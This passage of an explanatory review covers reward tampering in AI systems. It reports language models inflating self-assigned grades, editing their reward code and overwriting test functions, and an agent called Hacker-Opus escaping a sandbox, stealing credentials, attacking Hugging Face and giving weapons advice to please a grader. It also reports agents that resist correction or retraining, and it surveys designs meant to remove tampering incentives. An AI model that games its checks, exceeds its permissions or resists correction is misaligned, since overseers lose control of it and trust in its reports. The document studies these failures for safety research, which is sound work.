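The prompts in the honest and self-grade runs were identical, so any difference between them comes from the link between grade and reward.

When Llama graded its own summaries for reward, the reward climbed to about 0.95 while the true score stayed at about 0.05. In the control runs, both were about 0.20. Africa and Ting measure grade inflation as the average grade minus the average true score. For summaries, inflation was about 0.92 when the grade set the reward and about 0.55 when it did not, so the incentive explains only about 0.37 of the 0.92. Africa and Ting attribute the rest to overconfidence, but part of it may come from the ROUGE scoring, which gives a lower score to a good summary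 that uses different words from the reference. A model could rate such a summary fairly and still look overconfident.

Inflation was much lower for film reviews, at about 0.20. Africa and Ting suggest that an ambiguous task like summarising makes the certain reward from a false grade more attractive early in training. Another possible explanation is that grades cannot exceed 1, so a model with a true score of 0.8 can inflate its grades by at most 0.2, while one with a true score of 0.05 can inflate them by up to 0.95.

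REINFORCE made high grades more likely because they earned more reward, so neither model needed to have reward as a goal for this to happen. The same update also changed the words of the answer. Since these no longer affected the reward, nothing in the training kept them accurate, and Llama mostly stopped doing the task. Mistral still got about 75 per cent of its arithmetic right while inflating its grades, which shows that a model can tamper with its reward and still do the task.

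The experiment covers two small models and the easiest possible form of tampering. Africa and Ting also warn that a model that understood its situation might inflate its grades even if they had no effect on its reward, for example to influence whether its developers deployed it. The experiment could not detect this.

### A button that resets the needs

The models that graded themselves got more reward by inflating their grades. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Chase Metoyer studied a case where tampering instead of doing the task does not increase reward.

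The agent plays a small grid game called DoorKey, in which it has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. If it gets there at step $t$, it earns $1 - 0.9t/640$. It also has three artificial needs: to see new views, to pick up objects and to open doors. Each need is a number between 0 and 1 that starts at 0.5, grows a little at every step and falls when the agent does the relevant thing. The sum of their squares is called the drive, $D$, and the agent earns extra reward by lowering it:

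$$r_t = D_t - D_{t+1}$$

This signal should guide the agent towards the key and the door, and it does. In one setting, the agent learned the game in all 20 training runs with the signal, compared with 11 of 20 runs with only the reward for reaching the goal. Metoyer then added a button that set all three needs to zero, whatever the agent had done. Everitt and colleagues would classify pressing it as tampering with the information fed into the reward function, since the function itself doesn't change.

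However often the agent presses the button, its rewards for relief can never add up to more than 0.75. Each reward is one value of the drive minus the next, so all the values in between cancel:

$$(D_0 - D_1) + (D_1 - D_2) + \cdots + (D_{T-1} - D_T) = D_0 - D_T \le D_0$$

The drive starts at $3 \times 0.5^2 = 0.75$ and can't fall below zero. If the agent presses the button at once, it earns the full 0.75. If each need then grows by 1/160 per step, after 16 steps each need is 0.1 and the drive is 0.03. The agent loses 0.03 in reward as the needs grow, and a second press regains it. Discounting lowers the total, because each loss comes before the gain that offsets it.

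An episode in which the agent never reaches the goal is therefore worth at most 0.75. An agent that presses the button once and then takes a typical shortest route of 17 steps gets about 1.7 before discounting. Metoyer calculated the returns of several such routes on 200 layouts of the grid. With a discount factor of 0.99, the best route was worth at least 1.46 on every layout. The best policy tampers once or twice per episode but also solves the task.

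Agents trained with PPO did not find this policy. They learned the game in 2 of 80 training runs with the button, and in 71 of 80 runs with the same random seeds but no button. In a second game, KeyCorridor, they learned in none of the 20 runs with the button and all 20 without it. Because the reward gave the agents no reason to abandon the task, the failure came from the learning process rather than the incentive.

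The agents also pressed the button on only a minority of steps, and their policies were close to random. An agent choosing among its seven actions at random would press the button on 14 per cent of steps. The trained agents pressed it on 6 to 10 per cent of steps when the needs grew slowly and on 19 to 27 per cent when they grew faster. They picked up the key in most episodes but opened the door in only about one in six. Their average return was about 0.7, less than half the return from the best routes.

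Metoyer offers an explanation but has not tested it. A random agent would press the button about 91 times in a full episode, which keeps its needs low and earns it nearly all of the available 0.75. Such an agent rarely reaches the goal, so the frequent small rewards for relief may outweigh the rare large one for reaching it. Behzadan's Snake agents may have got stuck in a mediocre strategy in a similar way.

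Charging for each press brought the task back. The table shows the results for one setting, with 20 runs at each price.

| Cost per press | Runs that learned the game | Typical share of steps spent pressing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 3 | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 | 0% |
| No button | 20 | – |

In a simplified version of the grid, the best policy stops pressing once a press costs more than about 0.011. The change in behaviour came somewhere between 0.01 and 0.1, which fits, although Metoyer tried no prices in between. It was a surprise all the same. Metoyer had recorded predictions in advance and expected only 3 of the 20 runs to succeed at a price of 0.1. (Of 23 such hypotheses in the project, 9 turned out wrong.)

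The penalty works because the button does not affect it. The button resets the needs, while the game subtracts the penalty from the separate task reward. Bostrom's machine would escape the penalty by clamping the whole reward signal.

The experiment has other limits. Metoyer used one learning algorithm with nearly the same settings throughout, and never varied the setting that encourages random behaviour, even though the failed policies were almost random. The calculation of the best returns also assumes that the agent knows the whole layout, but the real agent saw only a seven-by-seven window of squares.

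### From flattery to editing the reward code

For the self-grading models and the agents with the button, tampering was one of the ordinary actions on offer. A language model that works on a computer may instead have to notice that it can reach its reward code and then edit it. Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) describes how Carson Denison and colleagues tested for this when Claude 3 was the company's current model.

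"Sycophancy to Subterfuge" (2024) trained a model on a sequence of tasks that allowed increasingly serious cheating. In the first, the model could earn reward by flattering users, agreeing with their political views. Later, it could alter a checklist so that unfinished work looked finished. Finally, the researchers gave it access to a copy of its own training code, including the part that calculated its reward. They never trained it in this last setting, so any tampering there had to carry over from the earlier tasks.

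The model edited its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about one in 730. In seven of those, it also hid the edit. (Turner's figure of 8 in 33,000 is close to this smaller count.) A model trained only to be helpful never tried to edit its reward in 100,000 trials. Tampering was very rare, but the difference between the models is too large to be due to chance.

Denison and colleagues then tried to remove the behaviour. Ordinary harmlessness training had no significant effect. Training the model not to flatter users substantially reduced the tampering but did not end it. Anthropic acknowledges that the set-up favoured tampering, since the researchers deliberately rewarded dishonesty, told the model it was in training and gave it a place to plan that it believed nobody would read. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review of such studies,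 calls the evidence on reward hacking weakly positive and notes that a sequence of tasks like this one may not arise naturally.

Later work produced far higher rates of tampering by letting training reward it. In *Steering RL Training*, a small open model, Qwen3-4B, earned reward for solving programming problems but could also overwrite *run_tests()*, the function that checked its solutions. Nobody prompted it to do so or gave it examples. In every run the researchers observed, it started overwriting the function within about 80 to 100 training steps, and it did so 79 per cent of the time in a later evaluation.

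The two rates measure different things. Denison's model never received reward for editing its reward code, so one in 730 is how often a general habit of cheating led the model to do so. Qwen's rate reflects direct reinforcement. After Qwen first overwrote its tests by chance, each rewarded success made another attempt more likely, as the update formula for policy-gradient methods predicts.

### What a model learns from cheating

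Two studies published by Anthropic suggest that a model's habit of cheating on programming tests can spread well beyond those tests, so developers who discover it may need to do more than correct the tests.

The first experiment, from November 2025, used real programming environments from Claude's development. According to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*, the model that learned to cheat in them also began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety tools, although nobody had trained or told it to.

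In a second, larger study, *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 production environments that they knew it could cheat in. They call the resulting model Hacker-Opus, and regard its training as a plausible stand-in for what Anthropic's normal training would have been without its efforts to prevent cheating.

The researchers then gave Hacker-Opus simulated hacking exercises modelled on real incidents. It broke out of its sandbox (the closed environment it was supposed to stay in), stole credentials and attacked other companies' systems to get an answer key. In one exercise it found notes from an earlier agent that had considered attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, but had stopped for ethical reasons. Hacker-Opus checked that the target appeared to be real and attacked it anyway. In another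 exercise it tried to take over the grader. The version from before the cheating training never made an unauthorised attack.

Hacker-Opus would also tamper with its own reward function, and it gave advice on building biological weapons when this would satisfy a grader. Its written reasoning focused strongly on getting a high score. Yet it seemed well behaved in tests without a clear grader, or where misbehaviour would not have raised its score. Qi and colleagues therefore describe it as seeking reward within the current episode. They add that ordinary alignment tests would hardly have revealed a problem.

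Hacker-Opus acted in simulations, and its creators chose environments where cheating was possible, so the study can't show how common such models are. But one of the simulations re-enacted a real incident from July 2026, in which a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a controlled test and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to a security evaluation. Qi and colleagues tentatively conclude that rewarding models for cheating in training is a plausible risk factor for such incidents.

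### How often current agents cheat

The best current figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It records how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect (Faisal, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, 2026). The table combines rates from Gray Swan's pages with others from a Ukrainian news report on the launch (InternetUA, *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти*, 2026).

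| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Cheating rates vary widely among models of roughly the same generation, from almost never to most runs, so training capable models with rewards doesn't inevitably produce a high rate. The low rates are less reassuring than they look, because Hacker-Opus also behaved well in many tests. A model that recognises a test for cheating might behave well because it expects to be scored on its honesty.

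Harder tests can also give different results. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured cheating by slightly older models in hacking exercises with explicit rules, using 475 runs for each model. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates of 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4, 12.6 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.1 per cent for Claude 4.7 Opus. When UK AISI asked the models about it afterwards, they did not consistently admit what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time, in some cases perhaps because they had misunderstood the rules.

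Cheating on a task is different from clamping a reward signal. One agent in Gray Swan's tests had to free space in a shared store of files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion. This was a bad way to free space, but the agent did not touch any reward. Agents working for a user usually have no reward signal to clamp. Tampering with the scorer comes closer, but it is only one of the behaviours in the total, and a false pass on one task is much less than permanently fixing a signal at its maximum.

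Turner argued that a high rate of cheating does not prove that a model wants reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* that a model can also seek reward without cheating, if it expects the grader to reward honest work.

### What the results say about each premise

Bostrom's argument starts from an agent whose only final goal is reward, and none of these experiments has produced one. Hacker-Opus comes closest, but it behaved well when no score was at stake, which suggests that it had kept other goals, or at least other habits, from its earlier training. Trial and error is enough to explain what the agents in the grid game and the models that graded themselves did, so they need not have had reward as their only final goal.

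The evidence is better for the claim that an agent may please its trainer only as long as this brings the most reward. Hacker-Opus had previously kept certain rules but broke them once doing so offered a higher score, and o3's honesty depended on what it believed the grader wanted. Africa and Ting's self-graded Llama also shows, on a small scale, how a trainer can lose control. Once the model set its own reward, the true score no longer affected its training.

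Whether seizing the signal earns more reward than doing the task depends on the set-up. The experimenters arranged for it to earn more in the tests where models graded themselves. In the grid game, giving up the task to press the button earned less, but the agents stopped doing the task anyway. So even if a designer proves that tampering earns less reward, a trained system may still stop doing its task.

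No experiment has tested whether an agent could seize its reward mechanism and keep it against opposition. In the experiments so far, the researchers owned the computers and could stop a run at any time. The break-in at Hugging Face shows that agents can get into systems their developers never meant them to reach, but those agents were looking for an answer key and did not keep lasting control of anything.

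Bostrom expects an agent that has fixed its reward signal at the maximum to defend that signal. Qi and colleagues found no evidence that Hacker-Opus tries to preserve itself or cares about reward beyond the current episode. An agent that cares only about the current episode gains little from controlling its signal after the episode ends, so these findings are weak evidence about how a system that treats its whole deployment as one long episode would behave.

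## Can an agent be designed so that it has no reason to tamper?

Locks, guards and penalties make tampering harder or less rewarding, but a sufficiently capable agent may get past all of them. Some researchers have therefore looked for designs that give an agent nothing to gain from tampering, even if tampering were easy. Everitt and colleagues collected the main proposals, worked out what each assumes, and applied them to their grid of rocks and diamonds.

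### Finding the incentive in a diagram

The analysis uses causal influence diagrams, which are drawings of decision problems. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for its rewards, and circles for everything else that matters, such as the state of the grid. Solid arrows run from causes to effects. Dotted arrows lead into a decision and show what the agent knows when it makes it.

An agent has an instrumental goal of changing something if it can do so and the change would raise its reward. On the diagram, that thing must lie on a path of arrows from one of the agent's actions to one of its rewards. In the rocks-and-diamonds grid, one path runs from an action through the diamond's position to the reward, which is how the designer meant the agent to earn reward. Another path runs through the settings of the reward function and gives the agent a possible reason to tamper.

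If no such path exists, the agent has no incentive. If one does exist, the agent may still have none. For instance, if the reward function already gave the maximum in every state, the agent could change the settings but would have no reason to. If every path from a thing to the reward passes through the agent's own later actions, the agent's only reason to influence that thing is to get better information from it, as when someone switches on a light to see what to do next.

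### Judging the future by the present reward function

According to Everitt and colleagues, Jürgen Schmidhuber may have been the first to run into the problem. He was designing Gödel machines, theoretical programs that can rewrite any part of their own code, including the part that defines their reward. His solution was to have the program imagine possible futures and score them with the reward function it has now. Everitt and colleagues call this current-reward-function optimisation. At time $k$, a standard agent maximises the first of these sums, and Schmidhuber's agent maximises the second:

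$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta_t) \qquad\qquad \sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta_k)$$

Here $S_t$ is the state of the world at time $t$, $\Theta_t$ is the settings of the reward function at that time, and $m$ is the last step. The only difference is the index on $\Theta$. The standard agent counts the rewards that future settings will produce, so it has a reason to change them.

In the grid, the settings start at +1 for rocks and −1 for diamonds. A standard agent earns 3 per step by flipping the diamond setting to +1 and pushing in both rocks and the diamond. An agent that evaluates outcomes with its current settings scores that same outcome at only $2 - 1 = 1$, because the diamond still counts as −1. It scores pushing in just the two rocks at 2, so it has nothing to gain from flipping the setting.

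The settings may still change for other reasons, such as a correction by the user. The agent then has a different reward function, and it may start removing the rocks it has just delivered. Everitt and colleagues call this time-inconsistency. How the agent behaves depends on whether it takes such changes into account when it plans.

Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that agents would want to preserve their reward function, so that their later actions keep serving their current goal. An agent that plans around future changes does this. It walks around the user, leaves the settings alone and gathers rocks. This also counts as tampering, because the agent has made sure that nobody can correct it, even though it has not inflated its reward.

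Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong took a different approach in their 2016 work on agents that people can safely interrupt. Applied to reward functions, their idea gives an agent that plans as if its current function would govern all its later actions, even though it won't. Such an agent has no reason to avoid the user. It heads for the rocks by the direct route, which crosses the user's tile. The user corrects its settings on the way, and it then gathers the diamond as intended.

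This success is partly due to the layout of the grid. The agent has no reason to avoid the user or seek them out, so if the user stood in a far corner, the agent would collect rocks indefinitely.

An agent that doesn't care whether its reward function changes can also be dangerous, because it has no reason to protect that function from accidents. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) compares three agents that can rewrite themselves. The "hedonistic" agent judges the future by the utility function it will have after the change. The "ignorant" and "realistic" agents both judge by the function they have now, but only the realistic one considers how a change would affect its later behaviour. The paper finds that only the realistic agent performs well. But an agent that protects its reward function may also resist correction, so designers have to decide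 which risk worries them more. Which risk they face may already depend on the algorithm they use, since some variants of SARSA, a standard learning method, seem to take changes into account when planning, while Q-learning seems to ignore them.

Both designs need assumptions that are easy to overlook. The reward function has to be private, meaning it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other people or machines could read the function, the agent might rewrite it to convince them that the agent would cooperate. The function must also score the state of the world and not its own settings. If the agent plans around changes, the function must also carry no information about what will happen next. Otherwise the agent might alter a setting to learn something useful from the user's reaction.

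### Dewey's observation-utility agents

Daniel Dewey's *Learning What to Value* also proposes an agent that doesn't treat the incoming reward as its goal. This observation-utility agent has a utility function over complete histories of its actions and observations, and the agent itself applies that function to every future it predicts. A large number arriving on the reward wire is then just another observation, with only the value that the function assigns it.

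According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), designers can try many ways to stop an advanced reinforcement learning agent from wireheading and find that it works against each one, but the problem "vanishes" with observation-utility agents. The incentive to overwrite the reward does vanish, but the incentive to falsify observations can remain, as it did for Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent, whose utility function depended only on observations.

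Dewey's agents can also learn their utility function, starting with a probability for each of several candidates. The forum post *value learners and wireheading* explains that such an agent has to judge an action by the utility function it will have afterwards. Otherwise, a drone that delivers sandwiches would choose its actions without considering what it was about to learn.

This sounds like the hedonistic agent's mistake. The post replies that for a value learner, a change of utility function is a step of reasoning, not a physical event. The agent's present beliefs determine which observations count as evidence for which function. Under those beliefs, editing a file in its own memory would not be evidence about what anyone wants.

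### Learning what the user intended

Everitt and colleagues call the general version of this idea direct learning. The agent tries to maximise the intended reward, which it never observes, and treats everything the user provides as evidence about that reward. Changing the tile settings would be pointless, because they don't affect what the user wants.

Suppose the agent thinks the user is equally likely to want only rocks or only diamonds. Pushing in the two rocks scores either 2 or −2, and pushing in the diamond scores either 1 or −1, so both average zero. If the agent asks first and then does the right thing, it averages $0.5 \times 2 + 0.5 \times 1 = 1.5$. Even if it were 90 per cent sure the user wanted rocks, asking would raise its average from 1.6 to 1.9. A direct learner that trusts the user therefore goes to the user as soon as possible, unlike the agent that just happens to pass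 by. If someone added an untrustworthy source of instructions to the grid, the direct learner would ignore it.

Under assumptions much like those for the earlier designs, the diagram shows that the agent's only reason to influence the user's feedback is to make it more informative. This is usually welcome, but an agent could also get more information by interrogating the user by force. *Embedded Agency* adds that an agent that learns from people might drug them if this made its job easier.

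A more basic difficulty is that the agent can't learn from data how the user's behaviour relates to what the user wants, because it never observes the intended reward. Somebody has to specify this relationship. One suggestion is to assume that users act more or less rationally. But feedback that the agent has corrupted may not look rational, so the assumption fails in the case it is needed for. An agent given the wrong assumption may also dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative and carry on.

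With counterfactual learning, the designer does not have to specify that relationship. The designer picks a harmless policy that the agent will not follow, and the agent maximises the reward function that the user would have given it if it had followed that policy. In the grid, the harmless policy might be to walk to the user and stay there. An agent that has learned how the user makes corrections can work out that the user would then have chosen diamonds, so it gathers the diamond. Bullying the user would achieve nothing, because it would not change what the user would have chosen under the harmless policy.

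This works only if users respond in the imagined world by the same rules as in the real one, and the agent has learned those rules. The agent may ignore a real correction if the user would not have made it in the imagined world. For instance, if the agent breaks a vase and the user then adds a rule about vases, the agent may ignore the rule because the user might never have added it under the harmless policy.

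The table summarises how each design behaves in the grid.

| Design | Behaviour in the grid | One way it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Standard agent | Sets both values to +1 and gathers everything | It tampers whenever this pays |
| Current function, plans around changes | Avoids the user and gathers rocks | It resists correction |
| Current function, ignores changes | Is corrected in passing and gathers the diamond | It may never meet the user |
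| Direct learning | Goes to the user, then gathers the diamond | It misreads what feedback means |
| Counterfactual learning | Infers what the user would have said and gathers the diamond | It ignores corrections that the harmless policy would not have prompted |

Agents that learn about the intended reward can also prepare for several possibilities for what that reward is at once, which may make them more careful about side effects. Everitt and colleagues suggest combining this with indifference to changes in the learning process. The user could then switch off the learning if it went wrong, and the agent would have no reason to resist.

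### Tampering with what the reward function sees

None of these designs helps if the reward function is intact but receives false information. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that finds a bug in its satellite receiver that makes it appear to be at its destination, so it stops driving. An agent that scores the future with its current reward function could do the same, because that function would give full reward for the false position.

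In a second grid built to study this, the agent sees only four tiles, and its reward depends on how many diamonds it sees in the goal area. One special tile adds a fake diamond to the agent's view. The fake diamond stays there as the agent moves, like a small picture taped to a camera lens. A standard agent collects four fake diamonds, one for each tile it can see, and walks to the goal area. If it tries to add a fifth, all the fake diamonds disappear.

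One remedy is to base reward on the whole history of the agent's actions and observations, so that the reward function can withhold reward if the agent visited the special tile. Everitt and colleagues show that a suitable function exists whenever some fixed policy reliably does the task. In their example, the function gives reward only if the agent takes one step up, one step right and then stops. But a designer who could write such a function could more easily program those steps directly. A practical version would have to reward success by many different routes, without rewarding any that only appear to succeed. Even then, the agent could replace the function, and the old one could no longer withhold reward.

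In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2011) proposed another remedy, which is to base the agent's reward on what it believes about the world. He took the idea from his concern for his dogs. He couldn't see them as he wrote, but he believed they were resting in the kitchen, and he judged their welfare from that belief. A television film could change what he saw without changing his opinion of the dogs, because he knew the film was make-believe.

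Hibbard's agent works in two stages. It first finds the program $q$ that best explains its history $h$ of actions and observations, allowing for how plausible the program was to begin with. It then calculates utility from the hidden states $z$ that this program implies:

$$u(h) = \sum_{z} P(z \mid h, q)\, u_q(h, z)$$

Suppose a diamond in the goal area is worth 1 and anything else is worth 0. If the agent sees a diamond there but remembers taping the picture to its lens, it might put the probability of a real diamond at 5 per cent. The utility is then 0.05, however convincing the picture looks. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), which restates the proposal, notes that such an agent may still experiment with a delusion box to find out how it works.

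The designer has to write the utility function before the agent learns its model, so the function must describe what to look for in the model, such as a person's name, address and photograph. If nothing in the finished model matches the description, the agent fails or has to keep looking. Hibbard accepts that the method will not work in every possible environment, and he supports it with two worked examples, not a general proof.

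Everitt and colleagues add that the reward function has to read the agent's beliefs correctly, and these may be stored as a list of numbers. One model might store "90 per cent sure it is a diamond" as (0.9, 0.1), while a retrained model stores the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). The old reward function would then encourage the opposite of what it encouraged before. An agent that foresees this may try to prevent its own retraining, while one that ignores future changes has no reason to. If the function misreads certain beliefs, the agent may also gain by getting itself to hold them.

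The agent's observations must also reveal the truth at least some of the time. In the second grid they do, because the agent starts with a clear view and can get it back by knocking the pictures off. Keeping track of the real diamonds therefore helps a model trained to predict future observations. If the pictures never came off, the agent might have no reason to represent the real diamonds.

### Treating reward as evidence

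Hibbard's approach still requires the designer to write down a utility function. Handing out rewards is easier, and Everitt and Hutter wanted to keep that convenience without the incentive to wirehead. In their value reinforcement learning, the agent treats each reward as evidence about an unknown true utility function. It starts with a probability $C(u)$ for each candidate function $u$ and updates these probabilities when rewards arrive.

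Their chess example shows that this change is not enough by itself. The agent can either reach a neutral position or lose the game. It thinks there is a two-thirds chance that losing is worth −1 and a one-third chance that losing is worth +1. A neutral position is worth 0 either way. If the agent loses on purpose and rigs its sensor to report 1, the evidence will fit only the theory that losing is good. The agent predicts that it will then believe this theory, so it values the plan at 1. It has manipulated the evidence to favour a goal that is easier to satisfy. Everitt and Hutter prove that the unconstrained agent always assigns the same values as an ordinary reward maximiser.

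They therefore restrict its actions. For every state $s$ that an action might lead to, and for every possible reward $r$, the action must satisfy

$$B(r \mid s) = C(r \mid s)$$

The left side is the agent's prediction of the reward it will observe, including the effects of any altered sensor. The right side is its prediction based on its beliefs about the true utility function. In the chess example, the agent is certain that the altered sensor will report 1, but it believes there is only a one-third chance that a lost game deserves a 1. The two predictions disagree, so the agent is not allowed to take the action.

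The agent can still lose with its sensor intact, but this is worth $\frac{2}{3}(-1) + \frac{1}{3}(1) = -\frac{1}{3}$, so it prefers the neutral position. For permitted actions in general, the value simplifies to

$$V(a) = \sum_{s,u} B(s \mid a)\, C(u)\, u(s)$$

which no longer contains the observed reward. The agent can go on learning, because the constraint applies only to what it expects before it acts. Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking for milk. Deciding to open the fridge should not change anyone's opinion about whether there is milk inside, but seeing the milk should.

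The agent only has to compare two of its own predictions, so the designer doesn't have to list the forbidden actions or know how a sensor might fail. In a small simulation with 20 states and 10 possible utility functions, an ordinary reward maximiser always chose a state in which its sensor reported the maximum of 3. The constrained agent chose only among permitted actions, and under most settings these all left the sensor working properly.

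The proof covers only a single action followed by a single reward, and Everitt and Hutter call their results a tentative starting point. The constraint rules out any action with even a tiny chance of leading to a state where the predictions disagree. It also doesn't detect every broken sensor. In the neutral chess position, the agent already expects a reward of 0, so a sensor stuck at 0 would pass the test, although the agent would have no particular reason to break it.

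The two sets of predictions also have to agree whenever the sensors are working, and nobody knows a reliable way to ensure this for a complicated agent. In the simulation, two well-chosen states with intact sensors were enough to work out the right probabilities, but there were only 10 utility functions to tell apart.

### Apples and movable blocks

Proofs like these describe agents that maximise a stated objective. A neural network in training may learn to pursue something else, so researchers also had to test the ideas on learning systems. In 2020 a team at DeepMind built *REALab*, a three-dimensional simulated world in which the reward is not protected from the agent. The world stores each reward as the distance between two blocks on the floor, and the agent can push, carry or throw the blocks. Moving one block falsifies the reward for a single step, while moving the other falsifies it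 permanently.

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) used this world to test an agent whose task was to collect apples. Small apples were worth 1. A large apple worth 10 lay behind a door, which the agent could unlock by standing on a sensor. Taking the large apple ended the episode. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent ignored the apples, went straight to the blocks and carried them to new positions.

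Their alternative replaces reward with approval, a score for how good an action is in view of all its consequences. Since the score already covers the future, the agent can set its discount factor to zero and simply choose the action with the most approval. It then has no reason to travel to the blocks, but it still has a reason to move them when they are within reach. To remove that reason, Uesato and colleagues separated the action the agent takes from the action it asks about:

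1. The agent draws an action $a$ from its policy and carries it out.
2. It draws a second action $k$ from the same policy, independently, and asks for approval of that one.
3. It receives a score $\tilde d$ for $k$, which the effects of $a$ may have falsified.
4. It updates its policy only for the action it asked about: $\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, \tilde d\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)$.

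Suppose honest work deserves an approval score of 1 and tampering deserves 0, but tampering adds 10 to whatever score the agent receives. If the agent asks for approval of the action it takes, it receives 1 for work and 10 for tampering. Now suppose it draws the action it takes and the action it asks about separately, with even odds each time. It then tampers half the time, whichever action it asks about, so the false points raise both average scores by 5, to 6 for work and 5 for tampering, and no longer favour tampering.

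The table shows how often the agents tampered and the value in points of the apples they collected. Uesato and colleagues counted an episode as tampering if the observed feedback differed from the true feedback by more than 10 at any time.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
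| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Ordinary learning with a secure reward channel | 6% | 14.8 |

The last row is a useful baseline because an agent with a secure channel gains nothing from the blocks and presumably knocks into them by accident. The best decoupled agent did no worse than this baseline. However, most of the improvement over ordinary learning came from using approval, and decoupling then removed much of the remaining tampering.

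To penalise tampering, Uesato and colleagues trained a neural network to recognise it and ended the episode when the network estimated its probability at more than 50 per cent. The network performed well on an agent that had been trained without the penalty. But the penalty failed when it was applied during training, because the agent learned to move each block a little at a time and tampered undetected in 46 per cent of episodes.

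The guarantee for decoupled approval requires tampering to change every score by the same amount. Uesato and colleagues think this assumption is too strong for many real settings. The assumption fails for what they call self-aggrandising actions, which raise the score only for questions about the same action, such as an assistant talking its user into valuing persuasion. The approval in the experiment also came from a network trained on the true reward. Real people would have to judge actions the agent never took and correctly foresee their consequences.

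### Screening each experience before learning from it

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) applies the old idea of judging by current values to the learning process. It treats every new experience as a proposed change to the agent. Before learning from the experience, the agent checks whether it would approve of what it would become.

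The agent first trains on a set of experiences that contain no hacking. From these it learns a reward model, which predicts the reward for each action, and a second function, which estimates the return from any point onwards. When a new reward differs noticeably from the prediction, the agent makes two copies of itself. Both train for the same number of further steps, but only one learns from the new experience. The agent then lets each copy act for $n$ steps in a model of the world and scores the result with its present estimates:

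$$\hat r_0 + \gamma\, \hat r_1 + \cdots + \gamma^{n-1}\, \hat r_{n-1} + \gamma^n\, \hat q$$

Here $\hat r_0$ to $\hat r_{n-1}$ are the rewards that the reward model predicts for the $n$ steps, and $\hat q$ is the estimated return after them. If the copy with the new experience scores at least as well as the other, the agent keeps the experience. Otherwise, it discards the experience and starts a new episode.

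Opryshko and colleagues tested the method on seven tasks, each with a false source of reward.

| Task | Intended behaviour | False source of reward |
|---|---|---|
| Box Moving | Move a box upwards | A cell that pays 5 points and leads the agent to move the box down |
| Absent Supervisor | Avoid a forbidden short cut | No penalty when the supervisor is away |
| Tomato Watering | Water dry tomatoes | A bucket that makes every cell look like a watered tomato |
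| Rocks and Diamonds | Deliver diamonds, not rocks | A switch that makes each rock pay 10 |
| Reacher | Move a robot arm to a target | 50 points for holding the arm in one small spot |
| Ant | Make a four-legged robot run forward | A sensor fault triggered by hard impacts at speed |
| HalfCheetah | Make a two-legged robot run forward | A sensor fault triggered by running fast with the front end low |

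Ordinary learners exploited the false rewards. The screened agents never saw the true reward, but they did about as well on the intended task as agents trained on it. These results are averages over ten runs per task. In a version of Box Moving where the extra 5 points did not interfere with the intended task, the screened agent accepted the experiences and learned to collect the points.

The two copies have to train for long enough to show how an experience changes behaviour. When Opryshko and colleagues compared the agent before and after a single training step, the check did not reliably prevent hacking. One step hardly changes behaviour, and by the time behaviour has changed, the agent's estimates already favour the hack. Replacing a suspicious reward with a large penalty also worked less well than discarding the experience. The penalties built up in memory and stopped the copies from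 learning the hack, so the comparison could no longer reveal it.

Opryshko and colleagues also tested a simpler method, which did almost as well. They froze the reward model after the initial training and let the agent learn from all its experience, using only the frozen model's rewards. This matched agents trained on the true reward in five of the seven tasks, but failed badly in Absent Supervisor, where the model was inaccurate. The agent can't rewrite a frozen reward model, but it can still exploit the model's errors. In one run of Ant, it found such errors and drove its predicted return far above anything achievable while its actual running collapsed.

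Screening depends just as heavily on that initial training. Without it, the screened agent hacked as much as an ordinary one, although in Box Moving 300 training steps were enough for every run to succeed. The four grid tasks required a safe version of the world, without the false reward, for this training. For the robots, random movements were enough, because they almost never triggered the fault. In Tomato Watering, the method worked only when the agent compared its copies in a world model that the bucket could not distort, which assumes that much of the problem of false inputs is already solved.

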